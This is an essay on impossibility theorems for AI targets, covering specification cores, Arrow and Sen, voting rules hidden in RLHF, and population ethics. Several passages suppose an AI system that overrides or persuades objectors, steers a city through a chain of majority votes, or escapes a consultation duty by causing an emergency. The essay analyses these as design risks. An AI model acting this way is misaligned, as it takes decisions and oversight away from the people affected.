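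Making the AI system more capable does not help, since it can already persuade or override anyone. If a weaker system could not persuade some residents, it could no longer guarantee both (a) and (b). Waiting for the last objector to die may not help either, since the next generation could inherit the disagreement. A ten-year deadline on (a) would make the requirements harder to meet.

The result also depends on what counts as steering. Letting the system answer factual questions might end more disagreements, but some would remain. If steering included only lies and threats, the system could guarantee all three through honest argument, provided that was enough to persuade everyone. But people who care about (c) would probably want it to cover more than lies and threats when one side can out-argue everyone else.

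### Clashes that depend on circumstances

Sometimes a mild assumption about the world is enough to make a set of requirements possible to guarantee. Pnueli considers an arbiter that fails only because a client might never release the resource after receiving it. If clients are obliged to release it, the arbiter can meet its requirements. Likewise, if the river always gives more than 30 days' warning, the system controlling the floodgate can always consult the residents and still open the gate in time. Similarly, the conditions in Sen's theorem about individual rights clash only for certain combinations of preferences.

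Any set of requirements that can be satisfied can also be guaranteed under a strong enough assumption. In the extreme case, one can assume that people and nature will do exactly what they do in one of the histories that satisfy the set. Requirements that nobody can guarantee therefore differ from requirements that clash only in some circumstances only in how much one has to assume. The city can check the assumption about the river against flood records. For the three requirements about the valley, one would have to assume that people always come to agree without help, which is what is in doubt.

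Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for assumptions that are as weak as possible and that constrain only the environment. Both conditions make sense for a city too. If the duty to consult residents applies only when there is no emergency, an official who can cause or declare an emergency can escape the duty. An AI system that controlled the river upstream could escape it in the same way.

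### Finding the smallest conflict

A long list of requirements may conflict because of only a few of them. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) defines a minimal unsatisfiable core as a set of requirements that cannot all be met, but where dropping any one would make it possible to meet the rest. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) applies the same idea to requirements that no policy can guarantee.

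One simple method is to remove each requirement in turn and check whether some policy can guarantee everything left on the list. If no policy can, the requirement stays out for good; otherwise it goes back. The city could use this method if it added two requirements to the three about the valley: (d) the system publishes its plans, and (e) residents can inspect its records.

1. Remove (d). The rest still conflict, so leave it out.
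2. Remove (e). The rest still conflict, so leave it out.
3. Remove (a). The system can guarantee (b) and (c) by waiting, so put (a) back.
4. Remove (b). The system can guarantee (a) and (c) by overriding objectors, so put (b) back.
5. Remove (c). The system can guarantee (a) and (b) by persuasion, so put (c) back.

The core is (a), (b) and (c). The method works because adding a requirement to a set that cannot be guaranteed never produces one that can. It needs one check per requirement, so a list of 20 takes 20 checks rather than one for each of its more than a million subsets. If the city instead tested whether some possible course of events meets all the requirements, it would find no conflict, because the residents might agree.

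The test also has to cover enough steps. Ielo and colleagues give an example of two requirements, one requiring something to be true after five steps and the other requiring it to be false then. In a search limited to histories of three steps, each requirement wrongly appears impossible by itself. A longer search shows that the two conflict with each other.

A list can have several cores, and which one is found may depend on the order in which requirements are removed. Maoz and Shalom illustrate this with a lift that serves three floors. The lift must start on the first floor, move at most one floor at a time, never move up when nobody has called it, eventually answer calls from each of the three floors, and keep returning to every floor forever. These nine requirements have six cores. One consists of starting on the first floor, never moving up without a call, and continually returning to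 the second floor. These three conflict because the lift can never leave the first floor if nobody presses a button.

Another core has four members: moving at most one floor at a time, never moving up without a call, answering calls from the first floor, and forever returning to the third floor. Suppose the lift is on the third floor and someone calls it to the first. After coming down, it can start back up while the call is still registered, but the call clears by the time it reaches the second floor. If nobody calls again, it can't move up to the third. Dropping any one of the four requirements would resolve the conflict, so this set is a core even though other cores are smaller, since "smallest" means only that no member is superfluous.

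A single core, like an impossibility theorem, does not show which requirement the designers should change, but comparing several cores can narrow the choice. The ban on moving up without a call is the only requirement in all six of the lift's cores, so it is the only one whose removal or weakening could repair the specification by itself. If the designers keep the ban, they must change at least two other requirements.

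## Combining preferences by voting and protecting individual rights

In the valley example, an AI system that respected every objection might wait forever. Cities usually vote instead. A process specification that relies on voting needs a rule for combining people's rankings into a collective one. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can meet five modest-sounding conditions at once.

### Arrow's five conditions

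Suppose a finite group of people each rank the same options, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these conditions for a rule that combines their rankings:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it strictly higher.
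4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone's ranking of two options stays the same, so does the collective ranking of those two, however people rank the other options.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. The five form a minimal core, like the conflicting requirements for the lift, because any four of them can be met together.

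| Rule | The condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of options | Social ordering |
| One person's ranking becomes the collective ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| A ranking written in advance, whatever people prefer | Weak Pareto |
| Borda count (points for each place in a person's ranking) | Independence |
| Majority vote among an odd number of people, used only when their preferences fit along a single scale | Unrestricted domain |

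A rule with an unrestricted domain has to handle every combination of people's rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so with three people there are 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Arrow wanted the rule to cover them all because a society chooses its rule before it knows what people will prefer. Anyone who writes a target for AI in advance is in the same position. But some preferences may never occur, and the rule need not cover those. For example, if selfish people are dividing a pie, none of them will want a smaller slice.

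Majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce cycles like the one over the three residents' drafts, where majorities of two to one preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Arrow thought the weak Pareto condition was beyond debate, except perhaps on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Non-dictatorship also sounds uncontroversial, although a "dictator" in Arrow's sense need not have any power. If one member of a three-person committee always copies the opinion of whoever sits nearest, he is on the winning side of every majority vote and so counts as a dictator, even though he only follows. This cannot happen with an unrestricted domain, because a dictator then prevails even when everyone else disagrees with him.

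Independence has caused more argument. Suppose three residents rank four drafts, and each draft gets four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. One resident ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first resident moves B to the bottom of his list, B falls to 9 points and A wins. Each resident still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but the collective ranking of the two has reversed. The first resident could also have moved B dishonestly to help A win. When critics raised this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

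On the other hand, the positions of the other drafts may carry useful information. Someone who ranks two drafts between A and B probably cares more about the difference between A and B than someone who ranks A and B next to each other.

Independence limits which preferences a rule can use, but the rule can still use other facts. A rule that satisfies independence can favour a transfer from a rich person to a poor one and oppose the reverse, even though the giver objects and the receiver approves in both cases. It could also give weight to whether a constitution came about by vote or by decree.

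### The order of the votes

Arrow first defended transitivity as part of rational choice. When critics asked why a society should have to be rational in the way a person is, he gave a different reason, which was that the final choice should not depend on the path taken to it. The economist Charles Plott made this exact in 1973. Divide the options into smaller groups, choose from each group, and then choose again among the winners. A procedure is path independent if the result is the same however one divides the options. If C(S) stands for the choice from a set S, then for any two sets,

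C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

Majority voting on the three drafts fails this test. If the clerk first pairs A with B and B with C, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If she first pairs A with C and B with C, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final vote. A clerk who knows everyone's preferences can therefore decide which draft becomes the constitution by choosing the pairings, even if she doesn't vote.

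Transitive strict preferences are enough for path independence, even when ties are not transitive. Sen found a rule that has this property and meets Arrow's other conditions, but he did not expect many people to like it. It ranks one option above another only if nobody objects, and treats everything else as a tie, so all three drafts would be tied. The philosopher Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule of this kind creates a group of oligarchs. When they all strictly prefer one option to another, society does too, and any one of them can stop society from strictly preferring an option he opposes. Under Sen's rule everyone is an oligarch. Path independence therefore requires either giving a small group special powers or giving everyone a veto, which favours doing nothing.

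Path independence is compatible with caring about process. Residents could rank whole histories, preferring those that include a free vote, and still object if the result depended on the order in which a clerk presented those histories to them.

### Where step-by-step approval can lead

A process specification might allow an AI system to make any change that a majority approves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share 100 coins. Each wants as many as possible and votes for any change that gives them more.

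| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First change | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |
| Second change | 0 | 51 | 49 | Ben and Cleo |
| Third change | 1 | 0 | 99 | Ana and Cleo |

Each step benefits two of the three people, yet Ana and Ben both end up with far less than they had at the start. They would now vote to return to the original division, which completes a cycle. Majority cycles can therefore occur even when people have selfish preferences over a pie, the case in which Arrow thought an unrestricted domain unnecessary.

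Requiring a larger majority may not help. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of some money. The first change takes everything from one person and splits it among the other 99. The second takes everything from another person, gives a tiny amount to the first and splits the rest among the remaining 98. If each later change takes everything from one more person, gives tiny amounts to those who have already lost their shares and splits the rest among the others, 99 people gain every time, and after 99 changes one person owns nearly everything.

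Only unanimity prevents the slide. If every change needs everyone's approval and nobody's preferences change, nobody can end up with a result they like less than the starting point. But unanimity would also prevent any change to the division of a fixed sum, however unfair the division was.

Majority votes can even lead to a result that everyone considers worse than the start. Suppose three residents rank four drafts as follows:

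- A, D, C, B
- B, A, D, C
- C, B, A, D

Starting from A, one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third majority prefers D to C. But all three residents prefer A to D.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved how far this can go in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). His theorem has these conditions:

- options are points in a space of at least two dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the amount of water the city stores;
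- there are at least three voters, each of whom has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it;
- voters compare two options at a time, vote honestly and decide by simple majority;
- every option loses to some other option.

Under these conditions, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. The last condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because with an odd number of voters who have different ideal points, an unbeaten option exists only if one voter's ideal point is in the middle and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A slight shift in one voter's ideal point can upset that balance.

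McKelvey proved that such a series exists, but not that votes will follow it. For that to happen, someone has to propose the options in the right order, and voters have to ignore how each vote affects later ones. If Ana had foreseen the third change, she would have had reason to reject the first. But an AI system that prepares every proposal and can predict every vote is well placed to find the series. Requiring majority approval for each step is then a weak limit on the outcomes the system can bring about in a city.

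The coin example would have gone better if each new proposal also had to beat the original division. The second change could still have passed, because Ben and Cleo prefer it to the original, but the third would have failed. This rule protects people only if they think well of the original division, and it gives that division more weight than any later one.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that even a very small amount of individual liberty can conflict with the Pareto condition.

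His example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. The three possible outcomes are that Prude reads the book, that Lewd reads it, and that nobody does.

- Prude would prefer that nobody read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it might broaden his mind. Next best is to read it himself, and worst is for nobody to read it.

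Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Then:

1. Prude's right puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto condition puts it higher.

Each option now ranks below another, so there is no best one.

The general theorem is that no rule can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimous ones, always leave at least one option unbeaten, and give at least two people the right to decide between one pair of options each. The book example covers rights over pairs that share an option. If both people have a right over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

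If the two pairs have no option in common, let one person decide between w and x and another between y and z. Suppose the first person ranks the options z, w, x, y from best to worst, the second ranks them x, y, z, w, and everyone else ranks them as the first person does. The group must prefer w to x and y to z to respect the two people's rights. It must also prefer x to y and z to w, because everyone does. The collective preference is therefore circular, which completes the proof.

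Sen's proof does not use Arrow's independence condition, and it requires only an option that nothing beats, not a full ranking. It does require people to care strongly about each other's private choices. If Prude cared more about avoiding the book than about what Lewd read, he would not prefer reading it himself to letting Lewd read it, so there would be no unanimous preference to complete the cycle.

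### Rights as limits and rights that people waive

Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that Sen had misunderstood what rights do. In his view, rights settle some features of the world rather than rank options for society, and any collective choice is among the options that remain. If Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, society has nothing left to rank.

This reply works well when rights conflict even without the Pareto condition. In an example like one of Gibbard's, two neighbours can each paint their own door white or yellow. One wants the doors to match, and the other wants them to differ. Whatever the colours are, one neighbour would rather repaint, so if rights determine the collective ranking of the options, that ranking is circular. On Nozick's view, each neighbour paints their own door, and there is no collective ranking that could be circular.

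Nozick's account works less well for the book. When Prude and Lewd exercise their rights, Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. Nozick removes the contradiction by dropping the requirement that the result respect unanimous preferences. People may still trade their way to results they all prefer, but rights alone don't guarantee it.

Gibbard's *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) keeps the Pareto condition but lets people waive their rights. Someone waives a right when exercising it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to an outcome they like no better than the one they rejected. If Prude exercises his right not to read the book, Lewd will exercise his own right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore waives his right, and the collective ranking, from best to worst, becomes "Prude reads", "Lewd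 reads", "nobody reads". Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind can avoid circular rankings for every combination of individual preferences.

Gibbard's rule derives the waiver from people's preferences, without requiring anyone to ask them. An AI system that applied it could work out that Prude would benefit from a deal and hand him the book. But Prude might have refused the deal, perhaps because he did not want to bargain over what he reads. People who think consent requires an actual decision would consider a predicted waiver no better than a predicted vote.

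An actual agreement raises a different problem, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it. The deal holds only if someone can make Prude keep reading, and Sen objected that such enforcement would intrude on his liberty. But if Prude can withdraw at any time, Lewd has little reason to agree. A target that lets people waive their rights but requires every commitment to stay reversible could therefore rule out the deals that made waiving attractive.

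### Voting rules hidden in AI training

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that voting theory should inform how developers handle disagreement among the people giving feedback.

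The usual scoring method is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), it assumes that a person prefers y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance. Training finds the scores that best fit everyone's combined comparisons and treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

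*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that fitting scores to people's comparisons of responses amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, if each response can have any score and there are enough comparisons. The best fit then makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, as the Borda count does.

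Suppose 100 people compare three answers to a question. Fifty rank them A, B, C; 25 rank them B, C, A; 20 rank them C, A, B; and five rank them B, A, C. In direct comparisons, A beats B by 70 to 30 and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 80 to 20. Suppose a fourth answer paraphrases C, loses to A and B by the same margins as C, and ties with C.

| Average win rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 62.5% | 55% | 32.5% |
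| With the paraphrase of C | 60% | 63.3% | 38.3% |

A has the highest score at first. Adding the paraphrase puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind and 70 people still prefer A to B. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this sensitivity to near-copies, or "clones", could matter in practice. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others. In this example, C and its paraphrase would share the weight of one answer. The method requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two responses are.

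Many developers instead take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A then stays first with or without the paraphrase. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that RLHF also respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison.

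#### When training overrides unanimity

The Borda count meets the Pareto condition, but real reward models may not. They have to score responses nobody has compared, so they cannot score each response independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are a weighted sum of a response's features. They proved that a broad family of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can then rank a response below one that everyone considers worse. These methods can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some weighted sum would produce it.

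Their construction gives each response two features. Suppose 60% of people prefer responses whose features have a higher sum, and 40% prefer responses with a lower first feature. The two groups rank responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. The best-fitting reward matches the majority's ranking and, because of where these responses lie, gives weight only to the first feature. The construction then adds a near-copy of each response, with the copy of (0, 0) at (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers this copy to the original because its sum is 0.01 instead of 0, and the minority prefers it because its first feature is lower. The trained reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original.

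Training must fit a single set of weights to all comparisons. Large or frequent differences affect the fit most, and large differences on which people disagree can outweigh a small one on which everyone agrees.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. The paper treats principles, instead of people, as the voters, so a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. For weighted sums, the paper shows that the Pareto condition holds in an idealised case where comparisons cover all directions evenly and all differences are the same size, but the majority condition can still fail.

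Ge and colleagues also proved that, with weighted sums, every rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair, including Copeland, must violate the Pareto condition. They then proposed a rule that uses Copeland scores but considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences, and it meets both the Pareto and the majority conditions. These proofs concern what can happen in specially built cases, so they do not show how often commercial models override unanimous preferences.

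#### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Even a perfect count of comparisons omits how much people care. In the earlier example of a ban, 60 residents each gained 1 point and 40 each lost 10. A survey of preferences would record only that 60 favoured the ban and 40 opposed it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much welfare a method can lose in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person values each response between 0 and 1, and welfare is the average of these values. A method's distortion is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the method achieves, in the worst case compatible with the comparisons. A distortion of 10 means people might get only a tenth of the welfare they could have had.

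Halpern and colleagues report that the result depends on how reliably people choose the response they prefer, which is measured by a number η. A person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one about 73% of the time when η is 1 and over 99% of the time when η is 5. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of standard reward learning is at least about η and at most a constant multiple of η². No method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

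The guarantee gets worse as people answer more reliably. People who barely care answer almost at random, which reveals how weak their preferences are. If everyone always picks their favourite, a slight preference produces the same answer as a strong one.

#### Lotteries and games

One way to deal with a majority cycle is to choose at random. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, when one option is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second. For the cycle among the three drafts, it gives each draft a one-third chance. If one option beats every other, as A does among the three answers, the lottery always picks it. Adding exact copies of an option does not change the result, but adding near-copies can.

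Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. It uses no reward model and treats training as a game between two versions of the language model, won by the one whose response people prefer. The goal is a version that no rival beats more than half the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved that the method's worst-case distortion is about η/2 when η is large, which matches the lower limit. At η = 20, the method guarantees roughly a tenth of the best possible welfare, whereas standard reward learning can fall to about a twentieth. The method remains optimal if the model must stay close to its earlier behaviour, provided it is compared with others under the same constraint.

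A tenth is still a weak guarantee. When there are only two options, a maximal lottery also gives all the probability to the option a bare majority prefers, so the other 49% may get nothing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that a model's behaviour should reflect groups in proportion to their share of the population.

Randomness is easier to accept for a chatbot than for a constitution. A chatbot can give different answers to thousands of people, so each side of a disagreement gets the answer it prefers some of the time. If a city picks one of three draft constitutions at random and can never change it, two-thirds of its residents must live under one that was not their first choice.

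### Strength of preference and restricted disagreement

Arrow's theorem applies to voting rules that use only rankings. If people can grade options as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", a rule can rank options by their median grade. When the number of people is odd and at least three, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one person's "acceptable" could be another's "terrible", a similar impossibility result applies.

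Sen proved that measuring the strength of preferences on a numerical scale is not enough either, unless the strengths of different people's preferences can also be compared. With such comparisons, a rule can add up gains and losses, an approach Harsanyi's theorem supports under certain conditions, or give priority to whoever is worst off. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's limits may not apply to AI systems for this sort of reason. An AI system would still need evidence that one person's loss is larger than another's gain.

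Better questions can provide some of that evidence. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which, under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one was enough to identify the different types of voters. Developers could then favour responses that suit everyone moderately well over those that please half the population a great deal and annoy the rest. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

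Being able to compare the strength of people's preferences does not resolve Sen's paradox, because the rights in it are supposed to hold however strongly other people feel. If Lewd's wish to improve Prude were strong enough, a rule that maximizes total gain would require Prude to read the book, regardless of his right to refuse.

Majority voting also works if people's disagreements follow a shared ordering of the options, such as from smallest to largest. Suppose residents are choosing the size of a reservoir, and each has an ideal size and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, pairwise majority votes then produce a consistent ranking. The winner is the median voter's ideal size, which as many residents consider too small as too large.

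Deliberation may help create such agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study in which Christian List and colleagues found that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. Requiring deliberation could therefore make it easier to satisfy a requirement to follow the majority.

The pattern is less likely to hold when an issue has several dimensions. A city could vote separately on the size of the reservoir and the level of taxes, and each vote might have a stable winner. But a majority could still prefer some other combination of size and taxes to the pair of winners, so the result would be stable only because the rules prevented anyone from proposing that combination.

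## Conflicting principles about populations

People who agree about everything don't need a voting rule, but their requirements can still contradict each other, because each person may hold several principles that rank options differently. Someone may believe that excellent lives matter more than numerous ones, that a small loss to a few can be worth a gain to many, and that adding good lives while benefiting everyone else does no harm. One further assumption, which hardly anyone would deny, makes these beliefs inconsistent.

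Philosophers have studied this problem most closely in population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. In his dissertation, Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) proposed several weak and appealing conditions for ranking populations and proved that no theory meets them all. Comparing people's welfare offers a way out of Arrow's theorem, but it does not avoid this result. Arrhenius (1999) points out in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that the population theorems arise once such comparisons are possible.

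### Four conditions

In what follows, welfare means how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for that person, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is excellent. Eckersley reports what he considers the simplest of Arrhenius's theorems. It has four conditions, which all apply when other things are equal:

- **Quality:** at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
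- **Inequality aversion:** take any group of well-off people, a lower level of welfare, and a level in between. If enough people are at the lower level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the level in between.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.
- **Dominance addition:** adding people with positive welfare, while raising the welfare of everyone else, does not make a population worse.

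Rejecting the quality condition leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

Suppose an AI system drafts plans for a new town, and ten people at 100 is a population of the kind that the quality condition describes. (Anyone who thinks ten is too few can start with ten billion, and the argument is the same.) The system produces four plans:

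| Plan | Population | Total welfare | Average | Compared with the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| Mixed | 10 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 | Not worse (dominance addition) |
| Equal | 1,010 at 2 | 2,020 | 2 | At least as good (inequality aversion) |
| Raised | 1,010 at 3 | 3,030 | 3 | Better (egalitarian dominance) |

Raised is therefore better than Start. But the quality condition requires Start to be at least as good as Raised, so no complete and transitive ranking meets all four conditions. Thomas's general proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* takes the same steps.

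The inequality aversion condition rules out only the view that no number of people gaining would be enough to justify the move from Mixed to Equal. This move may look like the weakest step in the argument because ten people fall from 101 to 2. Together they lose 990 points, while each of the others gains one. Someone who simply adds up welfare would therefore need at least 990 others to gain before approving the move. Someone who gives losses to the best-off 100 times as much weight as gains to the worst-off would need at least 99,000. The condition allows both views.

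Any three of the conditions can hold together, as some simple rules for ranking populations show:

| Rank populations by | Order of the plans, best first | The condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Raised, Equal, Mixed, Start | Quality |
| Average welfare | Start, Raised, Equal, Mixed | Dominance addition |
| Welfare of the best-off person | Mixed, Start, Raised, Equal | Inequality aversion |
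| Nothing (all populations are equally good) | All tied | Egalitarian dominance |

Some theorists reject dominance addition in a different way, by subtracting a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up. If the critical level is 10, the 1,000 newcomers in Mixed count for −9,000 and the plan fails. But Arrhenius shows that this rule can also rank adding one person whose life is bad above adding ten people whose lives are worth living. With the same critical level, adding ten people at 5 counts for −50, while adding one person at −10 counts for −20.

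### Approving every step

Suppose the AI system may replace its current plan with any plan that is not worse. A reviewer who holds all four principles checks each replacement and approves Mixed, then Equal, then Raised. She would have rejected Equal if she had compared it directly with Start, because Start is at least as good as Raised and Raised is better than Equal. Step-by-step approval can therefore lead to a plan that the same reviewer would have rejected at the beginning. The majority votes over 100 coins had a similar result, but they needed three people with opposed interests rather than one impartial person.

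The steps can also be much smaller. Arrhenius discusses a version in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* in which the best-off people are at welfare level 101 and the newcomers at 95. The next step puts everyone at 99, so the best-off lose two points and the newcomers gain four. Repeating the pattern eventually brings an enormous population down to lives barely worth living, though no step would alarm a reviewer who looked at it in isolation.

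If every proposal also had to be better than the original plan, as in the remedy for the coin example, she would reject Equal, and the town would keep Mixed, the most unequal of the four plans. If Mixed had been the original plan, the same rule would have let her approve both Equal and Raised.

Adding other values to the target does not remove the conflict. The conditions compare populations when all else is equal, so every plan could involve the same amount of consent, liberty and fairness. Arrhenius stresses that the problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. Eckersley expects similar theorems about freedom, knowledge and fairness, and thinks there are more about welfare mainly because people have modelled it mathematically for over a century.

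### The case against a complete objective

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single complete objective. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any complete ranking of populations violates some principle that people find very hard to give up.
2. Nobody knows which principle to give up, and there is no political consensus about it.
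3. A system that follows a complete ranking has, in effect, given one up anyway.
4. So such a system should have an objective that allows for uncertainty.

He has in mind autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal courts and software that allocates medical care, but he also applies the argument to rigid bureaucracies. A health service that allocates doctors' time affects how long and how well people live, and how many children they have.

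He considers five responses to the impossibility theorems:

- **Today's systems make only small decisions.** The stakes are lower, he agrees, but small decisions can already violate the principles, and a chain of them can do more damage than any one.
- **The system can learn its objective from people.** If what it learns is a complete ranking, the ranking still violates something. People who answer one comparison at a time may also approve every step of the cycle.
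- **A better formula could balance the competing aims.** Eckersley replies that any fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare breaks down when the population changes enough.
- **One of the unwelcome conclusions is acceptable.** He thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a system now, given how uncertain and divided people are.
- **The objective can include uncertainty.** This is the response he favours.

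Whatever the exchange rate, a large enough population at welfare 3 outscores Start. Suppose a system scores each population by its total welfare plus 1,000 times its average. Start scores 1,000 + 100,000 = 101,000 and Raised scores only 3,030 + 3,000 = 6,030, as the quality condition requires. But 100,000 people at 3 score 300,000 + 3,000 = 303,000. A higher exchange rate only raises the number of people needed to outscore Start.

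### Leaving some comparisons open

One way to include uncertainty is to use a partial ordering, which may leave two options unranked. Eckersley thinks a partial ordering is sometimes the right way to interpret people's answers. Existing training methods treat someone who can't choose between two actions as uninformed or indifferent, but she may be torn between aims she can't trade off.

He calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" if it requires one option to be at least as good as another, and the ordering leaves the two unranked instead of reversing them. Leaving one pair unranked is never enough to escape the cycle. Suppose Start and Raised are the only unranked pair. The other three conditions still make Raised better than Equal, Equal at least as good as Mixed, and Mixed at least as good as Start. By transitivity, Raised is better than Start, so the two are ranked after all. The same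 reasoning applies to every other pair in the cycle, so at least two pairs must be unranked.

For example, an ordering could leave Mixed unranked against the other three plans. It would then fully satisfy the quality and egalitarian dominance conditions, while dominance addition and inequality aversion would be uncertain. An ordering could instead leave Start unranked against the other three, which would make dominance addition and quality uncertain.

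The count of two uncertain conditions depends on the wording of dominance addition. As stated above, it requires only that the addition not make a population *worse*. If Start and Mixed are unranked, Mixed is not worse, so the ordering fully satisfies the condition. If Start is unranked against everything, quality is then the only uncertain condition. Eckersley's proof assumes that every condition requires "at least as good". Thomas shows that the weaker wording does not remove the conflict, since the other three conditions together would still make Start better than Mixed.

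A partial ordering does not reconcile the conditions either. Arrhenius's 1999 theorem allows some populations to be incomparable, yet no ordering fully satisfies all five of its conditions. A partial ordering can only fail more mildly, by leaving a principle unsupported instead of contradicting it.

#### Whether the gaps are plausible

Parfit came to think that some comparisons between populations are imprecise. It makes sense to ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but the answer could not be that they were precisely equal. In the same way, a slight loss in the quality of the best lives might be only imprecisely comparable with a gain for many others. In the long sequence, a population with everyone at 99 would then be neither better nor worse than one with some people at 101 and others at 95. If enough steps were like this, the starting population could remain better than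 the final one. Parfit admitted the claim was not plausible in itself, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

His solution requires him to give up more in the four-plan cycle. If he accepts that Mixed is better than Start, Start is better than Raised, and Raised is better than Equal, then Mixed must be better than Equal, however many people would gain from the change. Inequality aversion is then false rather than uncertain.

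Arrhenius also doubts that the small steps involve any conflict between values. In each step, the best-off lose a little, the worst-off gain more, and both total and average welfare rise. Parfit thought that something different in kind, such as art or deep friendship, was lost along the way. Arrhenius replies that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living, for example if sixty splendid years are followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Even if one person's slight loss and another's gain can be compared only imprecisely, that imprecision should presumably disappear when enough people gain.

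### Spreading doubt over several rankings

In Eckersley's other proposal, the system uses complete rankings but is uncertain which one is right. It might assign a 70% probability to one plan being better than another and 30% to the reverse. He proves that if n conditions form a cycle of n steps, at least one of the conditions fails with probability 1/n or more.

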